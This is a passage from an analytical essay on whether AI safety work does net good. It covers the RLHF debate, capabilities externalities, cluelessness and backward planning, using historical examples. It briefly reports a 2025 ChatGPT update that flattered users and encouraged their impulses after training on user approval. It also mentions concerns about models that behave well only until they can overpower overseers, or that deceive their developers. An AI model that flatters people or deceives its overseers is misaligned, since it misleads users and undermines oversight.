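The usual reply is that funders have to choose between programmes whether or not anyone can measure the risk, and a proxy lets them choose consistently. In a recent round of grants for careers in several fields, Coefficient Giving judged many of the applicants by how many career changes they could bring about for their cost. It also estimated about $5,500 of social benefit for each dollar spent, a figure it called early and uncertain. It is considering shared standards for how programmes track their results.

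The reply is right about errors that affect every programme equally. If a year of safety research is worth half what a funder thinks, every score halves and the ranking stays the same. But the share of trainees who would have entered the field anyway probably varies a lot between programmes. Suppose that, per $1 million, a fellowship places 50 people, 80% of whom would have entered the field anyway, and a course for newcomers places 20, for whom the figure is only 20%. The fellowship has added 10 people and the course 16, so a funder who ranks them by placements would wrongly choose the fellowship.

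A funder also can't use a ranking of training programmes to decide whether to fund training at all. That decision requires some estimate of how much a year of research changes the risk, and whether it raises or lowers it. If the average trainee does more to speed up AI than to make it safe, the programme with the most placements per dollar is the worst one to fund.

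## Learning from human feedback: when the sign of the effect is disputed

A safety technique can also make AI more powerful. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Researchers worried about existential risk developed its modern form, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. People who agree on most of this history still disagree about whether the work made the world safer.

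### How it works, and what it was for

RLHF has three steps. People compare pairs of outputs from an AI system and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this to Atari games and simulated robots. People watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. If the reward model gives the clips total scores of r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer clip A with probability

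e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Chess ratings work in a similar way. The researchers adjusted the reward model until its predictions fitted people's choices, allowing for a 10% chance that a person answered at random. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

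The paper gives two reasons for wanting this, safety and usefulness. The researchers thought that communicating people's real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards stopping the systems from exploiting faulty objectives. Many valuable tasks also have goals that are hard to specify, and overcoming this would "greatly expand the possible impact" of reinforcement learning. The same property of the technique could therefore make systems safer and products better.

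Other researchers had been training systems on human ratings or rankings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues described their contribution as making the approach work for much more complex behaviour.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Christiano planned to move on to language models almost immediately, but a prototype in 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and some of its members began applying the results to products. That effort became InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, which OpenAI announced in January 2022.

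A second line of work included WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. John Schulman led the team that built it and, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, also led the group that developed ChatGPT. In *What just happened?*, a critical history of AI alignment research, former OpenAI employee Richard Ngo (2026) quotes a member of the team who called ChatGPT "WebGPT minus the Web". As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code.

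| Link | Evidence | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper to RLHF for language models, 2019 | Some of the same people, who had planned it as the next step | Causal |
| Language-model work to InstructGPT, January 2022 | One team grew out of the other | Causal |
| InstructGPT and WebGPT to ChatGPT, November 2022 | Same method and, by Ngo's account, shared code | Causal |
| RLHF to ChatGPT's popularity | ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and based on a better model than GPT-3 | Disputed |
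| ChatGPT to the investment boom | The boom followed within months, but GPT-4 was already on its way | Partly just sequence in time |

"Causal" here means that the earlier work contributed to the later work, not that ChatGPT, or something like it, would never have appeared without the 2017 paper.

### Christiano's defence

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF, arguing mainly that it was a first step. He expected simple RLHF to run into trouble eventually, because people cannot always judge the consequences of what an AI system does, and because a system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. His proposed remedies included debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to evaluate harder work. Both require a system that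 can learn from a limited amount of expensive human judgement. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought even this was impractical, so they had little interest in the problems that would follow.

He also thought the side effects were small, because companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially, and training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

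He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have left an overhang, a gap between what AI could do and what people had got it to do. People would have underestimated AI for longer, he said, and progress would have been more abrupt when they found out. He did not defend all work on RLHF, and said that each project should address a failure that matters.

### Ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and that it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3.

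Christiano disputed that the $10 billion was counterfactual. He argued that the public had underestimated language models and would soon have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. On that view, ChatGPT mostly brought investment forward, so its effect depends on how many dollars it moved and by how long. Bringing $10 billion forward by four months has a much smaller effect than adding $10 billion that nobody would otherwise have spent.

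Christiano also objected that credit on this scale adds up to too much. One could credit similar sums to OpenAI's existence, GPT-3, Google's decisions and the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. This resembles the problem of the 50 advances in the Minuteman II missile, but Christiano later conceded that the limit was looser than he had implied. When causes are independent, their variances add up rather than their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

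Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He estimated that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that withholding ChatGPT altogether would have slowed AI by about one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

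### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap arises because Habryka thought much of the money would go directly into building general AI, so he counted each dollar as three to five ordinary ones. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's figure comes from a small chance that ChatGPT made competition between companies much more intense.

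These estimates are for releasing ChatGPT, and applying them to developing RLHF requires two more assumptions. In the table, the first row and Habryka's 50% reflect the two men's own estimates. The other percentages are made up.

| | Closer to Christiano | Closer to Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration from releasing ChatGPT | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Share of that due to RLHF | 10% | 50% |
| Share of RLHF's effect that nobody else would have supplied | 50% | 80% |
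| Acceleration due to safety researchers' work on RLHF | 0.1 weeks | 4.8 weeks |

The results differ by a factor of 48, although no single assumption differs by more than a factor of six.

The evidence on how much RLHF contributed is mixed. OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small version of InstructGPT to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Ngo cites this result against Christiano, believing that the larger model had already been trained on examples of good answers. But OpenAI's headline comparison was with the original GPT-3, so it shows the combined effect of the examples and RLHF.

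Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in early 2023, is also ambiguous evidence. Observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would suggest that a company needs RLHF to make a chatbot it can sell. But it repeated itself more than other models trained without RLHF, so Microsoft may have trained it badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, supports Habryka's side. Ngo quotes him as saying that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

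Anthropic and DeepMind both built chatbots with RLHF, but this is weak evidence that somebody else would have done the work, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and so did Irving, who led the work on DeepMind's RLHF chatbot. Ngo argues that the "someone else" in these arguments was mostly other researchers who also said they were working on safety. If three researchers each go ahead because the other two would do the work anyway, each is right that their own counterfactual impact is close to zero, but the work would not have happened if all three had held back.

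Both columns of the table show an acceleration, so whether RLHF raised or lowered the risk overall depends on how harmful a week of acceleration is and how much good RLHF did. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, or about 0.01 of a point per week. RLHF would then need to have lowered the risk by about 0.001 of a point to offset the acceleration in the first column, or about 0.05 of a point to offset that in the second. Under Christiano's theory of impact, much of that benefit was supposed to come from the more advanced methods that RLHF would make possible.

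### Did the next step arrive?

Ngo thinks it mostly did not. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled work on overseeing AI systems whose output people can't easily check, and neither got far. Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems, and Ngo doubts the company can reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it. He thinks a far-sighted researcher interested only in making AI more capable would have done little differently in the papers on RLHF for language models.

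Christiano had conceded part of this in 2023. He thought the most compelling argument against his impact was that most of the follow-up methods had not worked well with GPT-3 and needed models roughly 100 times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

Ngo also rejects the argument from overhangs. Speeding up one ingredient of AI now slows later progress only if something else, such as the supply of chips, will limit that progress. But people concerned about safety have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, which leaves fewer and fewer factors that could limit later progress. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the danger from a surplus of computing power. He later heard that Altman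 planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

Ngo doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to reason reliably about consequences on that scale. But he is confident that calling something "alignment research" no longer shows that it does good. Irving, who has since moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute, is less critical. He thinks the arguments for doing safety work inside AI companies are often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

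RLHF has had mixed results. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used in training. The method in the 2017 paper was meant to prevent models from pursuing faulty goals, and here the faulty goal was human approval. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues more hopefully that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. RLHF is probably one reason, but companies now combine it with several other kinds of training, so its share of the improvement is hard to isolate.

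### Research that moves the release date

The worry about RLHF is older than ChatGPT. In 2020 the researcher Andrew Critch scored ten areas of AI research by how much they help prevent existential catastrophe. He gave preference learning, which includes RLHF, 1 out of 10, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, 8. Critch expected companies to use preference learning mainly to launch products sooner, and argued that progress in alignment more generally would leave less time to agree on international treaties.

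This assumes that companies release a system as soon as it is reliable enough. Suppose a company is waiting for a reliability score of 90, and the score rises by one point a month. Research that adds three points brings the release forward by three months, but the system is no more reliable when it comes out.

One commenter replied that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. If the company instead waits for its reliability and speed scores to reach a certain total, and each rises by one point a month, the same research brings the release forward by only six weeks and makes the released system 1.5 points more reliable. Critch answered that reliability matters so much more than anything else that the first model is roughly right.

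Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, makes a related argument about problems that company leaders and governments can easily understand. If leaders won't release a system until those problems are solved, solving them brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders overlook. One objection is that competition might lead companies to release the system anyway, in which case solving a problem would make the system safer without bringing the release forward.

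In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside used the term "capabilities externalities" for the danger that safety research also speeds up the arrival of powerful AI. Unlike Critch, they thought making AI more attractive to release had a very small effect compared with directly improving its abilities. They wanted researchers to measure a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety.

Their example was anomaly detection in image classifiers. More accurate classifiers also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar images, so a researcher can seem to make progress on safety just by making a classifier more accurate. But on the trend they plotted, even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88% at this, where guessing would score 50%. They recommended methods that improve detection in particular, because a higher score requires them.

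They were wary of preference learning because people prefer smarter models, so training on people's choices may make a system more capable as well as better behaved. They also counted internet access as a general capability. By contrast, Ngo remembers that Schulman had presented WebGPT as partly an alignment project because he thought a model that could look things up would be more honest.

Such measurements probably would not have caught the problem with RLHF in 2017. Christiano and colleagues were trying to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning trained on a game's score, so a test on the usual games would mostly have shown no gain in ability. The commercial effect came five years later, after OpenAI combined the technique with much larger language models.

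### Other ways to backfire

Acceleration is only one of the possible harms. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) also includes bad regulation, political polarisation and a false sense of security. In an example from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, quoted in Anthony DiGiovanni's collection *Quotes*, a new alignment method might excite people so much that they adopt it instead of another approach. The new method might then fail when the other would have worked.

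Sometimes the sign of the effect depends on how likely one thinks a danger is. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out in the same collection that a small number of AI companies would be easier to regulate but would also hold a lot of power. Suppose a policy cuts the risk that humanity loses control of AI by a tenth, but adds one percentage point to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the policy is worthwhile only if the initial risk of losing control is above 10%. Toner's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that well-informed people put that risk anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

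Schmied tentatively thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that AI safety work as a whole has done more good than harm. Even at 60%, the expected effect would be negative if the harm in the bad case were more than 1.5 times the benefit in the good case. Karnofsky suspects that the odds for work in this area are closer to even than 51 to 49. At 51%, harm about 4% larger than the benefit would cancel it.

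### Cluelessness

Lists like these contain only the effects somebody has thought of. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life. About two thousand years later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Nobody can foresee most of the consequences of what they do, a predicament philosophers call cluelessness. Lenman took this to be a serious objection to judging actions by their consequences.

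A common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a great doctor. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for what she called simple cluelessness, but thought it failed for complex cluelessness, where people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. RLHF is a case of complex cluelessness. The reasons to think it helped, such as the methods it might lead to, are quite different from the reasons to think it did harm, such as the investment it attracted, so they lack the symmetry that would make them cancel.

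Someone in this position might use ranges instead of single estimates. Suppose they think RLHF lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 to 0.03 percentage points through better methods, and raised it by 0.001 to 0.05 points through acceleration. The net effect could then be anything from a fall of 0.029 points to a rise of 0.049, so they have no justified view of its sign. In *Quotes*, DiGiovanni similarly doubts that anyone can call work on AI risk positive or negative in expectation without making an arbitrary judgement.

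One could reply that funders have to choose anyway, since a funder who turns down every project with an uncertain sign will spend the money on something else or keep it, and those choices have unforeseen effects too. On this view, funders should act on their best guess, even if it is only slightly positive. But two careful funders could then make opposite guesses about the same project, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

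Another reply is that if the effects we know about look good on balance, the ones we don't know about may be good on balance too. Schmied has some sympathy with this, but DiGiovanni objected in the discussion that the known effects are a tiny and biased sample. The bias is easy to imagine with RLHF, since the people who knew most about it in 2017 had chosen to work on it.

Ngo proposes choosing as if many other people will make the same choice. This would at least make the three researchers in the earlier example count their joint effect, but it would not reveal effects that none of them had thought of.

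RLHF is only partly a case of cluelessness, however, because Critch described its main alleged harm two years before ChatGPT came out. Much of the disagreement is about the size of effects that people foresaw, and researchers could have measured some of those effects. For example, OpenAI could have offered the public two versions of ChatGPT, one trained with RLHF and one trained only on good conversations, and counted how many people came back to each.

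## Planning back from a distant goal: defence budgets, chess and Japan's decisive battle

Christiano defended RLHF by reasoning back from a distant goal, and the later steps turned out to be harder than he expected. Some critics think this is a general weakness of backchaining, which they consider useful for goals a few months away but misleading for goals decades away. The critics and their opponents have argued mostly with examples from outside AI.

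### A smaller defence budget

The activist Aaron Swartz, in *Theory of Change*, a blog post from March 2010, asked readers to imagine that they wanted to cut the US defence budget. Most people, he thought, would start from what they already knew how to do. A blogger would write a post about it, and an academic would publish some papers. Swartz called this a theory of action. A theory of change starts from the goal and asks, again and again, how somebody would concretely achieve it. His own chain went like this:

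1. The budget shrinks if Congress passes one with less money for defence.
2. For that, majorities in the House and Senate have to vote for it and the President has to sign it.
3. Politicians support a measure because they think it is right, because it will help them get re-elected, or because of pressure from their peers.
4. To use the first of these motives, somebody has to show them that a smaller budget would advance beliefs they already hold.
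5. A stranger who stopped Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, in a hallway would get a smile and a nod. The argument has to come from somebody she trusts.
6. The campaigner therefore has to find out whom politicians trust, and what would persuade those people.

Swartz stopped there, before reaching anything a reader could do that day. To finish the chain with an invented example, suppose a member of the House Armed Services Committee listens to a retired admiral who has publicly complained about the price of one type of ship. The campaigner could write to the admiral this week and offer to pay for an independent study of the ship's cost. A blogger who followed the chain might still end up writing something, but for one particular reader rather than the general public.

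Because each step is concrete, other people can find mistakes in it. The second step, for example, is too optimistic. In 2010 most bills also needed 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate, so a bare majority would often have failed. Two years earlier, Swartz had complained in *A Theory of Change* that most campaigns describe only the two ends of the chain. They ask people to write to a newspaper, and they say the world will then switch to clean energy, but they seem to expect a miracle in between.

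Working backwards from a goal can also fail to reach a step the planner knows how to take. Swartz wrote that he had wanted his book to be a bestseller and had worked backwards from sales to what readers need. Seth Finkelstein replied under the post that far more people want a bestseller than can have one, and that working backwards may only show that nobody knows how to produce one. That would still be worth knowing if it persuaded the planner to choose another goal.

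The choice of goal causes a different problem. Someone who wants a smaller defence budget probably wants it as a means to something else, such as fewer wars. An organisation built to cut the budget will hire budget experts and attract donors who care about spending. If a better way to prevent wars turns up five years later, the organisation may be unable to switch to it.

Swartz's own career was less orderly than his advice. He helped develop RSS, a format that lets people follow many websites at once. A contributor to *Why a theory of change is better than a theory of action*, a LessWrong discussion, observed that Swartz did such work because he thought good public conversation was important. He had a belief about what brings change and didn't need to know every step that would follow.

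### Chess and the number of predecessors

Critics of long backward chains often point to chess. Good players spend the opening and middle of the game building a general advantage, such as extra pieces or a safer king, and plan for a particular ending only once the position is simple enough. A player who began by choosing one checkmate and planning backward from it would pass up better chances along the way. The critics conclude that people with distant goals should build general advantages too, which for a research field might mean money, skilled people and a good reputation.

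One reply comes from the way computers search for routes. Suppose a route to a goal takes six steps, with ten options at each. A program searching forward may have to examine 10⁶, or 1,000,000, paths. If it searches three steps forward from the start and three steps back from the goal, it examines 10³ + 10³, or 2,000, and then looks for a point that paths from both sets reach.

The size of the saving depends on how many ways there are to arrive at each point. If each step forward has b options, and each point has c possible predecessors, then searching k steps forward and the remaining 6 − k steps backward produces

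b^k + c^(6−k)

paths. The table shows what happens when b is 10 and c varies.

| Predecessors of each point | Paths, forward only | Paths, backward only | Paths, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 64 | 42 (one step forward, five back) |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 (three steps each way) |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 20,000 (four steps forward, two back) |

The number of predecessors at each step can matter more than the number of steps. Going back twelve steps with two predecessors each gives 4,096 paths, while three steps with 30 predecessors each gives 27,000. Backchaining works poorly in chess because there are an enormous number of possible checkmates, and many positions could come just before each one. It works better for the defence budget because nearly every route to a cut passes through a vote in Congress.

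It is harder to say which of these cases existential risk resembles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of the main ways humanity could go extinct is short enough for a planner to consider each entry, but the entries are broad categories. "Badly designed AI", for example, covers thousands of possible failures with different causes. Planners can always shorten the list by describing the outcomes more vaguely, but then they have less idea what to do about any of them.

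People can also plan backwards at several levels of detail. The owners of a software company who hope to sell it may decide that they first need to release a new version. They have to fix a bug before the release, so they add code that records what the program is doing to help them find it. They don't plan the details of next year's version, because they will know more by then. Similarly, a chess player can aim for a safer king without choosing the final position.

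Even the idea of a general advantage depends on some knowledge of endings. A king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, so a player who is two knights ahead may still be unable to win. Similarly, in early 1968 North Vietnam and its allies attacked towns across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. They lost heavily, and anyone counting troops and territory would have called the attack a mistake, but it helped turn the American public against the war. American planners who had asked how South Vietnam could lose might have foreseen this. Tet was only partly a success for backward planning, however, because North Vietnam's leaders had also hoped to set off an uprising in the South, which never came.

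Backchaining is different from backward induction, a method from game theory, though some people treat them as the same. Backward induction starts from every possible ending, works out the best move just before each one, and repeats this until it reaches the present. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player facing one or two matches can win at once, so a player facing three loses, because either move leaves the opponent one or two. A player facing four or five should therefore leave three. Repeating this reasoning gives the best move for a pile of any size, whatever the opponent does. Computers have used the same method to solve chess endings with up to seven pieces.

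Backchaining involves only the one ending the planner wants. It takes much less work and doesn't require the planner to consider what an opponent would prefer to do.

### One battle to win a war

Critics of backchaining also cite the Japanese navy's preparations for war with the United States. At Tsushima in 1905, Japan's fleet destroyed a Russian fleet that had sailed halfway around the world. *Ghosts of Tsushima or Kobayashi Maru* (Major, 2022) recounts that Russia lost 27 ships, sunk or captured, and agreed to negotiate. Japanese planners came to expect that one great battle would also decide a war with the United States, and they worked back from that battle to the ships and tactics they would need.

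Aizawa's *Japanese Strategy in the First Phase of the Pacific War* says the Japanese navy intended to destroy the American ships already in the Far East, wait for the main American fleet to cross the Pacific, and sink it with battleships. NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, divides the battle into three stages. Submarines and raiding ships would first wear the Americans down during the crossing. Fast battleships, cruisers and destroyers would then attack at night, and the main battle line would finish off the fleet at dawn.

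Much depended on the first stage, as a simple calculation shows. In a model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, a fleet's strength in a gun battle is proportional to the square of its number of ships, because a larger fleet fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A 1922 treaty limited Japan's battleship tonnage to 60% of America's. If 60 ships met 100 equal ships, the larger fleet would win with √(100² − 60²) = 80 ships left. If submarines had already sunk 20 of the 100, the larger fleet would still win, with about 53 left. The submarines would have to sink 40 to make the battle even.

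The historian Jonathan Bailey notes that the planned site of the battle kept moving east as Japan's strategy became more offensive, while the ratio of forces the planners thought they needed hardly changed. They had worked out that ratio for a defensive battle.

The plan affected what Japan built. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that designers gave up range and living space for speed and firepower, and that the navy saw little need for supply and repair ships because it expected to fight near home. The submarines did have long range. Grogan (2011), in *Operating Below Crush Depth*, judges them among the most capable in the world, with highly trained crews and dependable torpedoes, but concludes that they accomplished little. The navy had prepared them mainly to help win the decisive battle, and used them much less against the merchant ships that supplied American forces.

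### The tankers

Japan's own merchant ships were even more important, because the country went to war largely over oil. When its army moved into French Indochina in July 1941, the United States cut off its oil. Japan planned to replace it with oil from the Dutch East Indies, which tankers would have to carry home. Within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Japanese merchant ships were working routes of up to 3,000 miles, according to *World War II*, a Naval Submarine League article on Japan's neglect of convoys.

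The navy did little to protect them for almost two years. Captain Atsushi Oi, who served on the staff of the escort fleet, told American interrogators after the war that the navy first took organised escort seriously in November 1943, after heavy losses (WW2DB, *Interrogation Nav 11, Captain Atsushi Oi*, 1945). Even then, commanders usually diverted the few escorts to the front (Globe at War, *Japan's Puzzling Failure in Anti-Submarine Warfare During World War II*). Japan lost more than 80% of its vessels during the war, mostly to submarines. Sakaguchi writes in *The loss of Japanese vessels during the first half of the Pacific War* that these losses contributed greatly to the collapse of the Japanese economy.

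The planners had thought about submarines. A US Navy account, *Japanese Anti-Submarine Warfare and Weapons*, says that the Japanese high command had considered almost every aspect of fighting them, including better depth charges and radar for escort ships, but that surprisingly little came of this. The Japanese navy had also known since 1939 how many merchant ships German submarines were sinking. Early results in the Pacific may have reassured it. According to Stille's *USN Submarine vs IJN Antisubmarine Escort*, American submarines made some 350 patrols in the first 13 months of the war, with few confirmed sinkings.

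### Was planning backwards to blame?

The critics say the navy fixed on one distant event and neglected everything that did not lead to it. The neglect of escorts fits this explanation well, but a longer backward chain would have exposed the mistake. Japan needed oil to keep fighting, tankers to deliver the oil, and escorts to get the tankers through. This three-step chain starts from the reason Japan went to war.

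Japan's leaders had not reasoned back from the end of the war. A government normally decides how it means to win before it plans its operations, but Aizawa points out that Japan did the reverse. The Emperor approved the army's and navy's operation plans on 5 November 1941, and the government adopted its only plan for ending the war ten days later. The navy had made a repeat of its 1905 battle the goal, and gave too little thought to whether winning it would make the United States give up. Russia had been in the middle of a revolution in 1905, whereas the United States could build another fleet and had ordered 1.3 million tons of new warships before the war began.

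A planner who started from "the Western powers leave our empire alone" could have listed several ways to bring that about. Japan could reach a diplomatic settlement, deter an attack, hold its territory on land, or control the sea. The decisive battle was a means only to the last of these. Defenders of backchaining therefore say that Japan's planners lacked imagination, which can ruin a forward plan just as easily. This is a fair reply, although a method that makes one ending vivid may also make it harder to imagine others.

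Backward induction would have exposed another weakness, since it includes the opponent's choices. As Aizawa notes, the Americans could decide when to fight the battle, and Japan's chances fell the longer they waited because the Americans were building ships faster. They therefore had good reason to wait, but the plan needed them to sail west early.

American naval officers had read the same theorist of decisive battles as the Japanese, Alfred Thayer Mahan, and at first regarded submarines as helpers for the battle fleet. After losing battleships at Pearl Harbor, they had to change their approach. They advanced from island to island, fought large battles when the circumstances suited them, and sent submarines after merchant ships. Both navies had planned back from a similar battle, so planning this way cannot by itself explain why only the American navy adapted.

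In January 1941 the commander of Japan's navy, Isoroku Yamamoto, warned that the navy had never won a convincing victory in war games of the decisive battle, and that officers usually stopped the games when Japan seemed to be losing. He changed the opening of the plan by attacking Pearl Harbor from the air, but he still sought a decisive battle. At Midway in June 1942 Japan lost four of its six best aircraft carriers. Major describes how the navy tried again in the Philippine Sea and at Leyte Gulf in 1944, and lost both times. He attributes this persistence to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the evidence contradicts, which people in a close group can relieve by reassuring one another.

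Other historians blame the organisation. Ramirez, in *Death from Below, Salvation from Above*, compares how relations between civilian and military leaders affected British and Japanese efforts against submarines. *Did a Failure to Plan for Anti-Submarine Warfare Doom the Imperial Japanese Navy?* (2019), a commentary on that essay in The Diplomat, attributes the delay mainly to disputes between and within the services. Oi blamed national character, claiming that the Japanese were too impetuous for tedious defensive work. The naval historian Hal Friedman criticises that language for suggesting a nation of children. His essay for CIMSEC, a maritime security group, adds that the US Navy had similar rivalries and lack of foresight.

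Japan might also have lost under any plan. In August 1940 a Japanese government study found that a war for the resources of South-East Asia would cut most basic civilian supplies by nearly half. In June 1941 the military high command concluded that it could not plan a war against Britain and the United States at once. Japan's defeat is therefore weak evidence about any method of planning. The navy's failure to protect tankers is better evidence, because the navy could have chosen differently. It is mainly evidence against stopping the backward chain at the wrong place.

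### Experiments with students

Psychologists have tested backward planning, though on much smaller goals. In *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) asked students to list the steps towards a goal either in the order they would take them or in reverse. The five studies involved about 300 students altogether, according to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*.

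Iasevoli (2018), in *Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests*, describes two of them. In one, 53 American undergraduates arranged 15 study activities for a real upcoming exam. In the other, 60 students at a Chinese business school arranged 15 activities to prepare for an imaginary job interview. Both times, the students who planned backwards said they would put in more effort.

Later studies in the series also measured behaviour. Students who had planned a week of study backwards completed more of the planned work. In another study, the two groups wanted similar exam grades, but the backward planners got better ones. The researchers then compared a midterm exam with a final exam, which takes more complicated preparation. For the final, backward planners felt clearer about the steps and less pressed for time. For the midterm, planning backwards made no difference to motivation and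 made students feel more pressed for time.

None of this shows that backward planning works for goals decades away. The students knew when the exam was, what it would cover and roughly how to study for it. In the first two studies, they also received a list of the steps. Someone planning to prevent a catastrophe has to discover the steps, and can be highly motivated to follow a plan that wouldn't work.

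Attempts to extend the result to longer periods have been discouraging. Ünlü (2024), in *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, asked 104 people to order 19 tasks for organising an event, with either one month or six months to prepare. The direction of planning had no detectable effect on motivation, though the study was designed to find only large effects. Backward planners rated the task's difficulty at 4.8 out of 7, against 3.4 for forward planners. They were more confident with six months than with one, but most people would expect to do better with more time.

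Boulton (2019), in *Started from the future now we're here*, studied people's plans for becoming who they would like to be. Across three studies, Boulton found some evidence that backward planning raised motivation for near-term visions, but no evidence that it did so for long-term ones. Boulton called the findings relatively inconsistent and advised companies to be careful about promoting such exercises.

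There is better evidence that backward planning makes people less optimistic about time. In the four experiments reported in *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin found that people who planned backwards predicted later finishing times. In the fourth, which used real projects, their predictions were also more accurate, but they did not finish any sooner. Backward planning could therefore help a funder who needs to know whether a research programme will be ready before a danger arrives.

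Backward planning may be risky for the same reason it motivates people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead* suggests that people who start from the goal assume their efforts succeeded, while people who start from the present have to think about obstacles. Assuming success may make a student work harder, but a planner trying to prevent extinction needs to think about those obstacles, and may have to separately list the ways the plan could fail.

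### An unreasonably specific story

An AI safety researcher recently advised some colleagues to "have an unreasonably specific story about the future", describing at least one concrete way today's work could lead to the outcome they want. Because of the conjunction fallacy, nobody should treat the story as a forecast. The exercise is meant to reveal when a researcher can't think of any way the work could help.

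One of the examples concerns a person deciding whether to test AI models for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Working backwards, they might reason that

- to avoid building an unsafe superintelligence, somebody will have to decide at some point not to train or release a dangerous system;
- a company is likelier to listen to its own testers than to outsiders, so the tester should work inside one;
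- biological weapons are alarming enough that a bad result might make the company delay the model or add safeguards;
- this particular test would tell the company something important about that danger.

The weakest step is probably the company's response. A tester has good reason to take the job if the company would act on a bad result, but very little if it would release the model anyway. Writing the story down shows people who disagree about the job which step they disagree on. It also saves time, because a tester who has accepted the first three steps only has to reconsider the last one or two for each new test.

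The other example is an argument for talking to friends and family about the risk of extinction. Countries will have to cooperate to avoid building superintelligence, and cooperation needs politicians, who pay some attention to the public. Friends and family are members of the public, and people are more likely to support an idea they have heard about. Every step is plausible, but together they show only that these conversations could help. The same person might achieve more by meeting their local representative or finding a larger audience.

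The same researcher suggests comparing actions by picturing a target with the decision-maker at the centre. For a treaty between the United States and China, the two presidents would be at the centre, their closest advisers in the first ring, and the policy writers those advisers read in the second. A person in each ring has perhaps a fifth to a tenth of the influence of someone one step further in, so a policy writer would have between 1/25 and 1/100 of a president's influence. An organisation such as BlueDot, which teaches people further out, can make up for their lower influence by reaching thousands of them.

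The chance of success matters as well. Suppose persuading a policy writer is worth 100 times as much as persuading a friend, but a campaigner has a 20% chance with the friend and only a 0.1% chance with the writer. Trying to persuade the friend is then worth twice as much, on average, as trying to persuade the writer. The campaigner should also count the effort each attempt takes, and an hour with a friend is usually easier to arrange.

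### Fake backchaining

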